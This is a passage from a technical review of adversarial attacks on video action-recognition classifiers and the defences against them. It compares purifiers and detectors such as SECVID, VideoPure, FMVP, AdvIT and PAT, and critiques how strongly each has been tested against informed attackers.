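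The video version may hold up better because Kinfu and Vidal's training formula uses attacks that pass through the generator, whereas Shen and colleagues trained on single-step attacks. *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders* took a similar approach with images and reports that its restorer resists adaptive PGD. Without the same test on video, 59.8% and 63.8% are best read as upper limits on these defences' scores against an informed attacker.

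### Results by attack type

Kinfu and Vidal also trained 3D APE-GAN and GAT on the four attack types they had used for AAT, again holding out the flickering attack. The accuracies (%) below come from the same 100-video tests.

| Attack | AAT | 3D APE-GAN | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean videos) | 92.6 | 92.7 | 79.3 |
| Saliency, one pass | 74.4 | 74.0 | 85.1 |
| Saliency, iterative | 74.9 | 76.6 | 86.3 |
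| Masked PGD | 67.5 | 63.1 | 81.9 |
| Border | 80.2 | 63.4 | 86.6 |
| Flickering (held out) | 53.1 | 55.3 | 58.1 |

3D APE-GAN has no clear advantage over AAT. Their scores are within five points on every row except border attacks, where AAT leads by almost 17 points. If the attacks were again designed without taking the generator into account, 3D APE-GAN also had an easier test than AAT.

GAT scores highest under every attack, but its accuracy on clean videos, 79.3%, is lower than its accuracy under any of the four attacks it trained on. Those attacks must have corrected some of its mistakes. GAT's classification loss covers only attacked videos, so the network may rely on traces that these attacks leave. Whatever the cause, the scores above 79.3% overstate its robustness.

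Under flickering, GAT's 15.8-point lead over the undefended network, which scores 42.3%, is unlikely to be due to chance, but its five-point lead over AAT could easily be.

### How SECVID rebuilds a frame

SECVID, the restorer that Song and colleagues propose, needs no attacked videos for training. It borrows from compressive sensing, a technique for recovering a signal from fewer measurements than it has values. Recovery is possible if the signal is sparse in some representation, meaning that most of its values there are zero or close to it. SECVID handles each frame in three steps:

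1. **Sparse transformation.** A network of ten convolutional layers turns the frame into a representation with four channels for each colour channel, or 12 values per pixel. Training pushes most of these values towards zero.
2. **Discretised compression.** SECVID replaces each vector in the representation with the nearest of 1,024 cluster centres. Song and colleagues find the centres beforehand by running k-means clustering on clean training videos.
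3. **Reconstruction.** Another ten-layer network turns the replaced vectors back into a frame, which goes to the classifier.

The replacement step is meant to remove small perturbations. If a perturbation moves a vector but leaves it nearest to the same centre, the reconstructed frame is the same as it would have been without the perturbation. But if a vector is near the boundary between two centres, a tiny change can send it to the other centre, and the step then makes the change larger.

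Song and colleagues train the two networks together on four losses. The content loss compares the original and reconstructed frames in the features of VGG-19, an image classifier. A pixel loss, which they call perceptual loss, is the mean squared difference between the frames. The sparsity loss adds up the absolute values in the representation. The temporal loss compares each reconstructed frame with its predecessor after correcting for motion:

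$$L_{temp}=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{1}{HWC}\Big\|x'_{t+1}-\mathrm{warp}\big(x'_t,\,\Omega(x'_t,x'_{t+1})\big)\Big\|_2^2$$

Here x′ₜ is the reconstructed frame t, and Ω is the optical flow between frames t and t + 1, which the SpyNet network estimates. The warp moves each pixel of frame t to where the flow places it in frame t + 1. A flicker or speck that appears in only one frame raises this loss, while ordinary movement mostly does not. Because the loss does not use the original video, a frozen picture would score perfectly, but the content and pixel losses prevent this.

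The reconstructor learns from the continuous representation, without the cluster centres, and receives replaced vectors only when SECVID is in use. Training took about 7.5 hours for UCF-101 and 15 for HMDB-51 on four graphics cards. Song and colleagues give these figures as totals, but the figures exclude the eight hours they report for the clustering.

### SECVID's scores and what they measure

Song and colleagues tested SECVID on 3,911 attacked videos. They kept only videos that the unprotected classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, so accuracy on this set is zero without a defence. The table gives the percentage of these videos that the classifier labels correctly after SECVID restores them.

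| Attack | C3D, UCF-101 | C3D, HMDB-51 | I3D, UCF-101 | I3D, HMDB-51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleFool, untargeted | 83.5 | 84.3 | 88.9 | 83.0 |
| StyleFool, targeted | 79.2 | 81.8 | 96.5 | 83.3 |
| U3D, untargeted | 92.3 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.4 |
| Geo-Trap, untargeted | 100.0 | 100.0 | 91.8 | 88.8 |
| Geo-Trap, targeted | 83.3 | 100.0 | 83.8 | 83.1 |

On UCF-101, SECVID recovers between 79.2% and 100% of the videos, and the paper reports that all seven rival defences score lower on average. The 100% scores come from small sets of 51 to 76 videos, so the true rates could be a few points lower.

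On clean videos, SECVID lowers C3D's accuracy from 78.3% to 73.7% on UCF-101 and from 60.2% to 56.9% on HMDB-51, and I3D's by a little over two percentage points on each dataset. It also makes classification take 1.71 to 4.40 times as long, adding about 7.5 milliseconds per video on UCF-101 and 24 to 26 on HMDB-51, whichever classifier is used.

Song and colleagues ran all five black-box attacks against the unprotected classifiers, so none of the perturbations took SECVID into account. Some may also have been easy to undo. In *SecVID*, the slides for their conference talk, Song, Cong and colleagues say the attacker queries the model until it misclassifies the video. An attack that stops there leaves the video just past the decision boundary, where many small changes would restore the correct label.

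Two other results support this. Without the cluster centres, SECVID only encodes and decodes each frame, yet it still recovers an average of 70.6% of the videos across the 20 combinations in the table, compared with 88.2% for the full system. And when Song and colleagues raised the attack budget from 8/255 to 64/255, a quarter of the pixel range, C3D's scores on UCF-101 changed little. They stayed at 100% under untargeted Geo-Trap and 92.3% under U3D, and fell from 83.5% to 78.1% under untargeted StyleFool. If the attacks had used the larger budget to defeat SECVID, the scores should have fallen much further.

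Image quality also suggests that SECVID replaces the attacker's perturbation with an error that nobody designed to fool the classifier, rather than simply removing it. The reconstructed videos generally have a peak signal-to-noise ratio below 30 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error above 8 on the 0–255 scale. An ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 can't cause an error that large, so after such an attack the restored video is usually further from the original, pixel for pixel, than the attacked video was. Replacing the perturbation is enough when the attacker doesn't know about SECVID, but an attacker who does can try to shape the new error too, as Carlini and Wagner did with APE-GAN.

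### What the clusters and the temporal loss contribute

The cluster centres help in all 20 combinations, by 17.6 points on average. Fewer centres should remove more of the perturbation but also more of the detail. The best results mostly came with 1,024 centres, the largest number Song and colleagues tried, so more might have been better still.

Removing the temporal loss lowers C3D's accuracy by an average of 4.4 percentage points on UCF-101 and 6.9 on HMDB-51, and I3D's by 2.8 on UCF-101. Song and colleagues report the gains from including it as 5.2%, 8.3% and 3.3%, which are relative increases.

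Their fourth figure, a 9.1% gain for I3D on HMDB-51, is doubtful because it depends on a score of 100% for the full system under untargeted StyleFool, while the main results give 83.0% for the same test. With 83.0%, the average gain shrinks from 7.5 points to 4.1, and SECVID does 10.7 points better against that attack without the temporal loss. The loss probably helps a little overall, but it is hard to say how much because the paper gives no spread across training runs.

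### The patch attack

Song and colleagues also report an attack on SECVID itself, which their slides call adaptive. It places a square patch covering 5% of every frame. They adapted public code for adversarial patches on images, kept its default settings, and made 75 untargeted adversarial videos for each pair of classifier and dataset. With SECVID, C3D classified 82.7% of them correctly on UCF-101 and 74.7% on HMDB-51, while I3D classified 89.3% and 72.0% correctly. With 75 videos, the 95% confidence interval for the 72.0% figure is about 61% to 81%.

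These results are useful evidence about a different, visible kind of attack, but they are not a full adaptive test. Song and colleagues say the patch targets the sparse transformation because it changes only a small part of each frame. That makes the attack sparse in pixels, which has no particular connection to the sparse representation SECVID learns. They don't describe computing gradients through SECVID or searching for patches that survive it.

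The SECVID paper predicts that the defence will stop white-box attacks as well as it stops black-box ones, but it does not test this because the code for certain white-box video attacks was not public. PGD would have been enough for the test. Both of SECVID's networks have ordinary gradients, and BPDA can get past the only step that blocks gradients, the replacement by cluster centres. EOT is unnecessary because SECVID uses no randomness when it runs, and the two ten-layer networks are small enough to make 100 or more PGD steps practical.

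Keeping SECVID's weights secret might not help much. Carlini and Wagner assumed the attacker did not have the weights of MagNet, an image restorer, and still beat it by training their own copies and attacking those. At least 99% of the resulting images also fooled the original. Carlini and Wagner recommend this test for any defence that relies on hidden parameters. SECVID would be easy to copy because it trains on clean videos from public datasets and needs no access to the classifier.

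## Purifying video with diffusion and flow-matching models

SECVID rebuilds frames with two small networks. Other defences use a large generative model, usually a diffusion model, which produces realistic images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* established this approach in 2022 with DiffPure, an image defence that adds a little noise to an attacked image and then denoises it. DiffPure makes no assumptions about the classifier or the attack.

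Purifiers score well against attackers who don't know about them, but their scores against attackers who do are hard to interpret because many tests rely on approximate gradients. Computing exact gradients through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory.

### How noise helps remove a perturbation

A diffusion model mixes an image x with noise according to a fixed schedule:

$$x_s = \sqrt{a_s}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_s}\;n$$

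Here n is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $a_s$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the step number s rises. A network learns to predict n from the mixture. To denoise, the model removes part of the predicted noise at each step until it reaches s = 0.

Suppose an attacker has changed every pixel value by 4 on the 0–255 scale, and the purifier stops adding noise at $a_s$ = 0.9. Diffusion models usually scale pixels to run from −1 to 1, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 40 on the 0–255 scale, while the attacker's change shrinks from 4 to 3.8. A denoiser trained only on clean images with added noise will tend to remove both.

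But the noise hides the perturbation without destroying it. Someone who knew the sign of each of the attacker's changes could multiply the noised clip's 4.8 million values by those signs and add up the results. The noise would largely cancel out while the attacker's changes accumulated, shifting the sum by about 200 standard deviations of its noise. The denoiser therefore has to remove the perturbation, and an attacker who knows the denoiser can look for one that it leaves in place.

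Adding too little noise may leave part of the perturbation in place, while adding too much forces the denoiser to generate much of the picture and may turn one action into another. In tests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *DiffAttack* (2023) found that clean accuracy fell as the diffusion process got longer, while robust accuracy was highest at a moderate length. It also found that gradients are easier to compute when the process is short, so part of the benefit of a longer process may come from hampering the attack. *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) objects to using the same noise level everywhere because this damages normal pixels along with those that carry the attack.

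Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, write purification as a search for the image x that minimises

$$L_{fid}(x,\,x_{adv})+\lambda R(x)$$

The first term keeps the result close to the attacked input, and R is low for natural-looking images. The paper's own purifier compares a coarse result c, from a heavily noised copy of the image, with a fine result f, from a lightly noised one, then moves the image towards c + γ(f − c). On CIFAR-10, raising γ from 0.5 to 1.5 raised clean accuracy from 82.3% to 93.1% and accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD from 73.6% to 87.0%. At γ = 3, clean accuracy was 91.5%, but accuracy under attack dropped to 55.8%. The attacks used approximate gradients, so the trend is more informative than the exact accuracies.

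### Why image purifiers do badly on video

An image purifier can clean a video one frame at a time, but it must run every denoising step on every frame. With 100 steps, a 32-frame clip needs 3,200 passes through a large network. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FMVP*, timed DiffPure on an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card. DiffPure took 35.91 seconds per video with DDPM, the standard random sampler, and 3.62 seconds with DDIM, a deterministic sampler that can take fewer, larger steps.

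DDIM can use fewer steps without becoming less robust. *ADBM* (2024) tested DiffPure on images with 100 steps and with five. With DDIM, the reduction to five steps changed robust accuracy from 41.2% to 42.2% and clean accuracy from 93.5% to 92.4%. With DDPM, it lowered clean accuracy from 90.5% to 68.8%.

Purification can also make a video inconsistent from frame to frame. If each frame gets its own noise, the denoiser fills in the lost detail slightly differently each time, so a still wall appears to shimmer. A 3D network may respond to this shimmer as if it were motion.

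### How VideoPure purifies a clip

VideoPure, the defence that Jiang and colleagues propose, works on the whole clip together and adds no random noise. It has four stages:

1. An encoder compresses the frames into smaller arrays (latents), on which the diffusion model works.
2. VideoPure adds noise by running DDIM in reverse. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the first frame, and VideoPure copies that prediction to every frame.
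3. DDIM then removes the noise. At each step, the model estimates the clean video, and VideoPure adjusts its result to reduce a spatial loss and an optical-flow loss.
4. The classifier labels the estimates from the successive denoising steps, and the label with the most votes wins.

With the standard DDIM update, the second stage changes the latent z of frame i as follows:

$$z^{i}_{s+1}=\sqrt{a_{s+1}}\;\frac{z^{i}_{s}-\sqrt{1-a_s}\,\hat n_s}{\sqrt{a_s}}+\sqrt{1-a_{s+1}}\;\hat n_s$$

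The fraction estimates the clean latent, and $\hat n_s$ is the network's noise prediction for the first frame. Every frame gets the same $\hat n_s$, so subtracting one frame's latent from another's cancels it. After noising, the difference between two frames is √a_s times their original difference.

The noising therefore preserves movement, which is the purpose of copying the prediction. However, it also preserves any part of the perturbation that changes from frame to frame, which only the denoising and guidance can remove. A perturbation that flips its sign between frames would test this directly.

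VideoPure's spatial loss applies within each frame. Its optical-flow loss applies between frames and, like SECVID's temporal loss, penalises differences that remain after correcting for motion. SECVID uses its loss only in training, but VideoPure minimises both of its losses for each video it purifies. This optimisation inside the purifier makes exact gradients harder to compute.

### An attack that raised accuracy

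Jiang and colleagues tested VideoPure on 101 videos from UCF-101 and 100 from Kinetics-400, with a budget of 4/255. They report that it outperformed other purifiers overall, including DiffPure. The results below are for the non-local network on UCF-101, which scored 8.9% under PGD without a defence.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Accuracy | Videos correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.0% | 97 of 101 |
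| TT | A substitute network | 55.4% | 56 of 101 |
| PGD | The classifier | 94.1% | 95 of 101 |
| PGD with BPDA | The classifier and the defence | 100% | 101 of 101 |
| PGD with DiffAttack | The classifier and the defence | 89.1% | 90 of 101 |

The BPDA attack failed completely. Accuracy rose from 94.1% to 100%, although this attacker knows more than the plain PGD attacker. This is higher than clean accuracy because the attack corrected the four mistakes that the system makes on unaltered videos. *Keep It Real* (2025) also found that an approximate-gradient attack on an image purifier left accuracy above its starting level, and concluded that the gradients were of no practical use. A second attack on a diffusion purifier used 100 PGD iterations and cut worst-case accuracy to 14.1% on 64 images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

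BPDA is poorly suited to attacking purifiers because it assumes that an output that looks like the input also changes as the input does. A purifier is designed to remove small changes in its input, so its output can closely resemble the input without changing in the same way. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, list BPDA with EOT as ineffective against diffusion purifiers.

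The black-box result is also much lower than the others. An informed attacker could run TT, so VideoPure's accuracy against that attacker is at most 55.4%. This comparison is valid only if both attacks use the same budget. Wang, Zheng and colleagues note that transfer attacks often use 16/255, and a larger budget could explain much of TT's success.

Jiang and colleagues say they designed VideoPure to trap the attacker's optimisation, which is close to a description of gradient masking. To address this concern, they also test it with DiffAttack and AutoAttack. DiffAttack, which was designed to attack diffusion purifiers, computes gradients through the purification process in segments to save memory and adds a loss on the intermediate reconstructions.

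DiffAttack lowered VideoPure's accuracy to 89.1%, from 94.1% under plain PGD, so VideoPure passes the basic consistency check on that pair of attacks. AutoAttack lowered it to 73.3%, but on only 30 videos, which gives a 95% interval of about 56% to 86%. Knowing which part of AutoAttack succeeded would help, because if its gradient-free search succeeded on videos where its gradient attacks failed, that would be direct evidence of gradient masking.

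### What better attacks did to image purifiers

DiffAttack and AutoAttack provide better evidence than BPDA, but experience with images suggests that they may still overestimate robustness. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) attacked three purifiers with exact gradients. They saved memory with gradient checkpointing, storing only the image and noise from each purification step and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. This roughly doubles the computing time.

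The table gives accuracies (%) on 510 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, using 50 purifications of each attacked image. The energy-based model, another kind of generative model, purifies images through repeated random steps.

| Purifier | BPDA with EOT | DiffAttack | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 86.1 | 61.6 | 42.8 |
| DDPM purifier | 76.5 | 67.7 | 35.3 |
| Energy-based model | 49.8 | – | 6.1 |

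Depending only on the choice of gradient, DiffPure either appears to stop most attacks or fails more than half the time. The gap between DiffAttack and exact gradients depends partly on how the tester counts successes. DiffAttack's own paper reported 46.9% for DiffPure, but Du and colleagues found 61.6% when they rechecked its images, which is much further from the exact-gradient figure. *ADBM* also used full gradients and got 45.8%.

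AutoAttack has a similar problem. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion purifiers, and instead uses 200 PGD steps with 20 random runs per step.

Randomness is part of the reason these purifiers are hard to attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested an attacker who knows the random numbers in advance, and concluded that diffusion purifiers mainly use randomness to avoid effective attack directions. They have little ability to remove perturbations when the attacker can predict the randomness. VideoPure's noising is deterministic, so it lacks this protection. An attacker wouldn't need EOT for that stage, and the remaining obstacle is getting an accurate gradient.

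*DiffBreak* argues more broadly that a gradient attack in effect targets the diffusion model and can steer it into producing adversarial images itself. It attributes the apparent robustness of diffusion purification to inaccurate gradients and to tests that purify each attacked image only once.

### The test VideoPure still needs

VideoPure still needs to be tested against a long PGD attack with exact gradients through every stage. The gradient would have to pass through the encoder, the copied noise, the denoising steps and the guidance, and the attack would have to raise the classifier's loss on all the estimates used in the vote. Gradient checkpointing makes such a test possible, but it would be slow. Du and colleagues say that 100 steps can take several days on some image purifiers, and video would take longer.

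The guidance needs particular care. Wesego and Rooshenas write one step of an optimisation-based purifier, and its derivative, as

$$z'=z-\eta\nabla L(z),\qquad \frac{\partial z'}{\partial z}=I-\eta\nabla^2L(z)$$

where L is the guidance loss, η is the step size and I is the identity matrix. The second derivative of L describes how the guidance changes when the attacker changes the video. Standard software drops this term unless the tester asks for it, and the attack then treats the guidance as fixed.

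Omitting the second derivatives can invalidate a test. CLIPure, an image purifier that optimises in the feature space of the vision-language model CLIP, had a reported accuracy of 91.1% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. When Wesego and Rooshenas kept the second derivatives, accuracy fell to 0%.

Optimisation-based purifiers do not always collapse like this. Under AutoAttack with gradients through the full optimisation, TARO kept 71.1% accuracy on 128 images, and a version that also uses a learned model of perturbations kept 87.5%. Both results are self-reported, and AutoAttack may not be the strongest test. VideoPure could still be fairly robust, but the published tests can't show whether it is or whether its gradient is just well hidden.

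A tester could attack a simple few-step purifier and send the resulting videos to VideoPure, which would take less compute because it doesn't need VideoPure's gradients. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used this approach on images, running PGD through a simple DDIM purifier and giving the results to other purifiers that fed the same classifier. At 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across filtering, compression and diffusion defences.

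### How FMVP works

FMVP, which Tang, Zhang and colleagues published in January 2026, replaces diffusion with flow matching. A flow-matching model learns a velocity for every value in a video, and following these velocities turns a starting point into a realistic clip. The training paths are straight lines, so the model can generate the clip in few steps.

An earlier image purifier, FlowPure, learns to go directly from the attacked image to the clean one. Tang, Zhang and colleagues argue that on video this encourages lazy learning. The two videos are almost identical, so a network can get a low error by changing very little and leaving much of the perturbation in place. FMVP first destroys part of the attacked video with a random mask m:

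$$x_0=m\odot x_{adv}+(1-m)\odot n$$

FMVP keeps each value where the mask m is 1 and replaces it with Gaussian noise where m is 0. During training, it keeps a random 20% to 60% of the values, although in the paper's algorithm listing this is the share masked. FMVP masks each colour value in each frame separately, so when half the values are masked, only one pixel in eight loses all three colour values. The network therefore usually has some information about the pixel it must fill in, as well as about its neighbours.

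Training then picks a random time τ between 0 and 1 and a point on the straight line from $x_0$ to the clean video $x_1$:

$$x_\tau=(1-\tau)x_0+\tau x_1$$

The correct velocity along this line is always $x_1-x_0$, and the main loss compares the network's prediction v with it:

$$L_{CFM}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v(x_\tau,\tau)-(x_1-x_0)\big\|^2$$

The second loss compares the strengths of the spatial frequencies in the two velocities. Low frequencies describe broad shapes and high frequencies describe fine detail, where Tang, Zhang and colleagues expect to find much of the perturbation. With F for the Fourier transform of each frame, the version in their algorithm is

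$$L_{FGL}=\big\|W\odot\big(|F(v)|-|F(x_1-x_0)|\big)\big\|^2$$

and the total is $L_{CFM}+0.2\,L_{FGL}$. (The corresponding equation in the paper's text compares v with the interpolated video instead, which seems to be a slip.) The weights in W fall from about 1.1 at the lowest frequency to just over 0.1 at the highest.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues describe this loss as suppressing high-frequency noise, but a low weight only makes the loss less sensitive to errors at those frequencies. As written, the weights also depend on distance from one corner of the Fourier output. Broad stripes slanting one way are close to that corner and their mirror images are far from it, so one pattern gets about nine times the weight of the other even though both are equally coarse.

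FMVP purifies a video by masking parts of it, filling those parts with noise and following the predicted velocity for about ten steps. This takes 1.44 seconds per video, 2.5 times faster than DiffPure with DDIM but far slower than SECVID, which adds milliseconds.

Two of the three versions are trained on videos attacked with PGD or with the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for a very small ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label. The third, generalist version is trained only on clean videos with masks and noise.

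### FMVP's results

Tang, Zhang and colleagues tested on UCF-101 and HMDB-51, with C3D and I3D as classifiers. The PGD and CW attacks are gray-box, and DiffHammer is adaptive. PGD and DiffHammer have a budget of 8/255. The table gives scores averaged over the two datasets, in per cent.

| Purifier | C3D: PGD | C3D: CW | C3D: DiffHammer | I3D: PGD | I3D: CW | I3D: DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
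| DiffPure with DDPM | 72.5 | 81.5 | 8.5 | 74.5 | 82.0 | 7.5 |
| DiffPure with DDIM | 78.0 | 79.0 | 12.0 | 77.5 | 80.0 | 8.0 |
| FlowPure | 79.0 | 80.5 | 14.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 12.5 |
| FMVP, PGD version | 87.5 | 81.0 | 22.0 | 88.5 | 83.0 | 20.5 |
| FMVP, CW version | 78.5 | 89.5 | 17.5 | 86.0 | 90.0 | 20.0 |
| FMVP, generalist | 83.5 | 85.5 | 32.0 | 85.5 | 86.0 | 29.5 |

FMVP does best against the attack it trained on. The generalist is a fairer comparison with DiffPure because neither trains on attacks, and the generalist leads both versions of DiffPure in every column. On UCF-101 with C3D, it leads FlowPure by only one point under PGD and one under CW.

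Tang, Zhang and colleagues selected 500 videos per dataset that the classifier had labelled correctly. They define robust accuracy as the share of successfully attacked videos that purification restores to the correct label. SECVID's scores are also calculated only over videos that the attack fooled. If an attack fools 90% of the videos, purification restores 84% of those, and 95% of the rest stay correct, the score is 84%, while ordinary accuracy on the attacked set is 0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 95%, or 85.1%. This definition therefore tends to give slightly lower scores than the usual one in gray-box tests. But the selection leaves out videos that the classifier got wrong before the attack, so these scores can't be compared directly with results on a full test set.

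Almost all the accuracies for a single dataset are whole numbers, although a test on 500 videos should often produce fractional percentages. The scores may be rounded, or may come from about 100 videos, in which case differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. FMVP may also benefit from its training split, which is a random 60% of the clips. UCF-101 contains several clips from many of its source videos, so the purifier may have trained on footage very similar to its test videos.

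FMVP doesn't depend much on the classifier used to generate its training attacks. The version trained on PGD attacks against C3D restored 86.0% of PGD-attacked videos for I3D and 89.0% for R3D, another 3D network.

The ablation suggests that masking matters more than the frequency loss. Averaged over the datasets, masking alone raised the PGD score from 79% to 84%, while the frequency loss alone raised it to 80%. However, the full method's row looks stronger than it should, because no single network achieved all three of its scores. Its PGD, CW and DiffHammer scores match the best results of three different versions of FMVP.

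The model can also detect attacks, because attacked videos tend to produce a larger initial velocity. In a random pair of one attacked and one clean video, the attacked video has the larger velocity 98% of the time for PGD and 79% for CW. These attacks were not designed to keep the velocity small, which an informed attacker could try to do.

### FMVP against an informed attacker

On C3D, the generalist scores 83.5% under PGD and 32.0% under DiffHammer, while DiffPure with DDPM drops from 72.5% to 8.5%. A high gray-box score is therefore a poor predictor of how a purifier will perform against an attacker who targets the whole system.

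*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) is designed to attack purifiers that use randomness. Different random runs can have conflicting gradients, and EOT averages them into a direction that may work poorly. DiffHammer concentrates on the most vulnerable runs instead. This makes it a much more suitable attack than BPDA, so the 29.5% to 32.0% that remains under DiffHammer is the better evidence of FMVP's robustness.

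Even so, this is probably an upper limit. To save memory, Tang, Zhang and colleagues computed gradients through a four-step version of FMVP but tested the resulting videos on the ten-step version, so they optimised the attack against a slightly different defence. Gradient checkpointing through all ten steps would remove this mismatch. They also used only five random runs per step, compared with 20 in *AMRM-Pure*.

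The definition of robust accuracy also becomes unclear here. A 32% score could mean that FMVP corrects the classification of 32% of the videos that fooled the classifier alone. It could also mean that, of the videos that had already fooled FMVP and the classifier together, 32% were classified correctly by chance when FMVP ran again with a new random mask.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the generalist does best because it makes gradients harder for an attacker to estimate. That would be gradient masking again, and an attacker who estimated the gradients better could remove much of the generalist's lead over the other versions.

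An attacker can also submit the same video repeatedly. Each submission gets a new mask, so a video that FMVP classifies correctly in 90% of runs would have only a 35% chance of being classified correctly in all of ten independent attempts. Wang, Fu and colleagues recommend repeated evaluation for this reason, but the FMVP paper does not report how its scores change with the number of attempts.

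## Using consistency between frames when the model is run

VideoPure and FMVP rely on a large generative model that has learned what real video looks like. A defender can also use the video itself as a reference. In most clips, each frame is the previous frame with a few things moved, so the defender can predict one frame from another and check whether the prediction matches the actual frame. Perturbations often make the match worse. PGD, for example, changes every pixel of every frame to raise the loss, but its objective does not require those changes to be consistent from one frame to the next.

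Several defences check or restore consistency between frames when the model is run, without training the model on attacked videos. The simplest ones only detect an attack and leave it to the operator to reject the video.

### AdvIT: predicting a frame from earlier ones

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, built a detector that works with several kinds of video model, including networks that outline objects or estimate a person's pose. It checks a frame as follows:

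1. Estimate the optical flow between an earlier frame and the current one.
2. Add a little random noise to the flow.
3. Move the pixels of the earlier frame along this flow, which gives a *pseudo-frame*, a prediction of the current frame.
4. Run the model on the real frame and on the pseudo-frame, and measure how much the outputs differ.
5. Repeat with up to k earlier frames, and flag the current frame if the outputs disagree too much.

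On clean video, the two outputs are nearly the same even though the pseudo-frame is only approximate. Its root-mean-square error was between 0.045 and 0.13 in three tasks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 11 to 33 on the 0–255 scale, which is more than a typical attack changes pixel values. This error barely affects the output because it isn't designed to cause a mistake. An adversarial perturbation has to fall on particular pixels to work, and a pseudo-frame built from a different frame does not reproduce it.

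For action recognition, the detector scores the whole clip. Xiao and colleagues used a CNN+LSTM classifier, in which an image network processes each frame and a recurrent network (the LSTM) then produces class scores for every frame in turn. They join the scores for all N frames and C classes into one long list and convert it into a probability distribution. With P for the distribution from the real frames and Q for the one from the pseudo-frames, the inconsistency score is

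$$s=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\big]$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. A 3D convolutional network usually gives one set of scores per clip, not per frame, so this version of the test would need some adaptation.

Xiao and colleagues report results as AUC, the probability that a random attacked example gets a higher score than a random clean one. In their main tests against attacks on individual frames, AUC was 97% or more for segmentation, pose estimation and object detection. In a separate test, they varied the size of the perturbation and found that larger ones were generally harder to detect in pose estimation and object detection. In object detection with one earlier frame, AUC fell from 98.3% when the attack could change pixels by 2 to 83.5% when it could change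 them by 32. Using five earlier frames raised AUC for the larger perturbation to 95.2%.

### What AdvIT's adaptive attack left out

Xiao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and wants the pseudo-frames to give the same wrong output as the real frame. Let $E_t$ be the perturbation of frame $X_t$, g the model, Y the output the attacker wants and R the flow estimator. The attacker minimises

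$$\ell\big(g(X_t+E_t),Y\big)+\frac{1}{30}\sum_{z=1}^{30}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ell\Big(g\big(\mathrm{warp}(X_{t-i},\,R(X_{t-i},X_t+E_t)+\alpha_z)\big),Y\Big)$$

The attack uses expectation over transformation (EOT), averaging over 30 draws of the flow noise α. Xiao and colleagues report that the detection rate "stays almost the same" under this attack and that detection takes 0.03 to 0.4 seconds.

This is a much better test than most video defences get, but an important limitation is that the attacker optimises only the current frame. The pseudo-frame takes all its pixels from the earlier frame, so the attacker can influence it only by distorting the flow.

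An attacker who controls the whole video could optimise all the frames together, so that the perturbation on a moving arm moves with the arm. The warp would then carry the earlier perturbation to roughly the right place, and the two outputs could be the same wrong answer. The flow noise would shift the perturbation slightly, so it would have to work despite small displacements. AdvIT's results don't show how hard that is.

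### PAT: detecting sudden changes

Thakur and Li, in *PAT* (pseudo-adversarial training), avoid optical flow altogether. Their detector is a small convolutional network that examines *transition frames*, each of which is the average of two neighbouring frames minus the frame between them:

$$X^{tr}_t=\frac{X_{t-1}+X_{t+1}}{2}-X_t$$

Subtracting each frame from the average of the frames before and after it removes static backgrounds, leaving the edges of moving objects and any perturbation that changes from frame to frame. For example, a pixel that brightens steadily from 100 to 104 to 108 gives 0, but if an attacker adds 6 to the middle frame only, it gives −6.

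Thakur and Li train the detector without using any attacks, by teaching it to tell clean transition frames from the same frames with Gaussian noise of randomly varied strength. With ordinary frames instead of transition frames, the detector was right about 52% of the time, which is close to guessing. With transition frames but noise of a single strength, it correctly classified 80.1% of frames under a sparse attack, which perturbs only some frames, but 64.7% under a dense attack, which perturbs them all. Varying the noise strength raised these figures to 83.6% and 83.5%.

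PAT flags a video when at least three of its frames look attacked. On UCF-101, it detected 92.9% of videos under the sparse attack and 88.3% under the dense one. Its AUC against the sparse attack was 97.6%, compared with 97% for AdvIT, too small a difference to show which is better. PAT's main advantage is speed, as it takes about 0.01 seconds.

There is a simple way around PAT, however. Suppose the attacker adds the same pattern δ to every frame. The average of the two neighbours then contains δ, the middle frame also contains δ, and the subtraction removes it:

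$$\frac{(X_{t-1}+\delta)+(X_{t+1}+\delta)}{2}-(X_t+\delta)=X^{tr}_t$$

The detector receives the same input as it would from the clean video, except at pixels already at the limits of the brightness range. It therefore cannot flag the attack however well it is trained, and the attacker doesn't need its weights. But the attacker has to find one pattern that works for the whole clip, so they can choose only 150,528 values at 224 × 224 pixels, instead of 4.8 million for 32 frames. Neither of the two attacks in Thakur and Li's tests was designed to exploit this weakness.

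### Jia, Wei and Cao: detecting, then denoising

A detector alone cannot recover the correct label. *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (Jia, Wei and Cao, 2019) uses detection to decide how to clean the video.

Jia and colleagues' detector labels each frame separately, using a CNN+LSTM with the links between frames removed. A frame is an exception if its label differs from both neighbours' labels, and the exception index α is the share of such frames. The detector classifies a video as clean if α is below 0.175, as the target of a sparse attack if α is between 0.175 and 0.3, and as the target of a dense attack if α is above 0.3.

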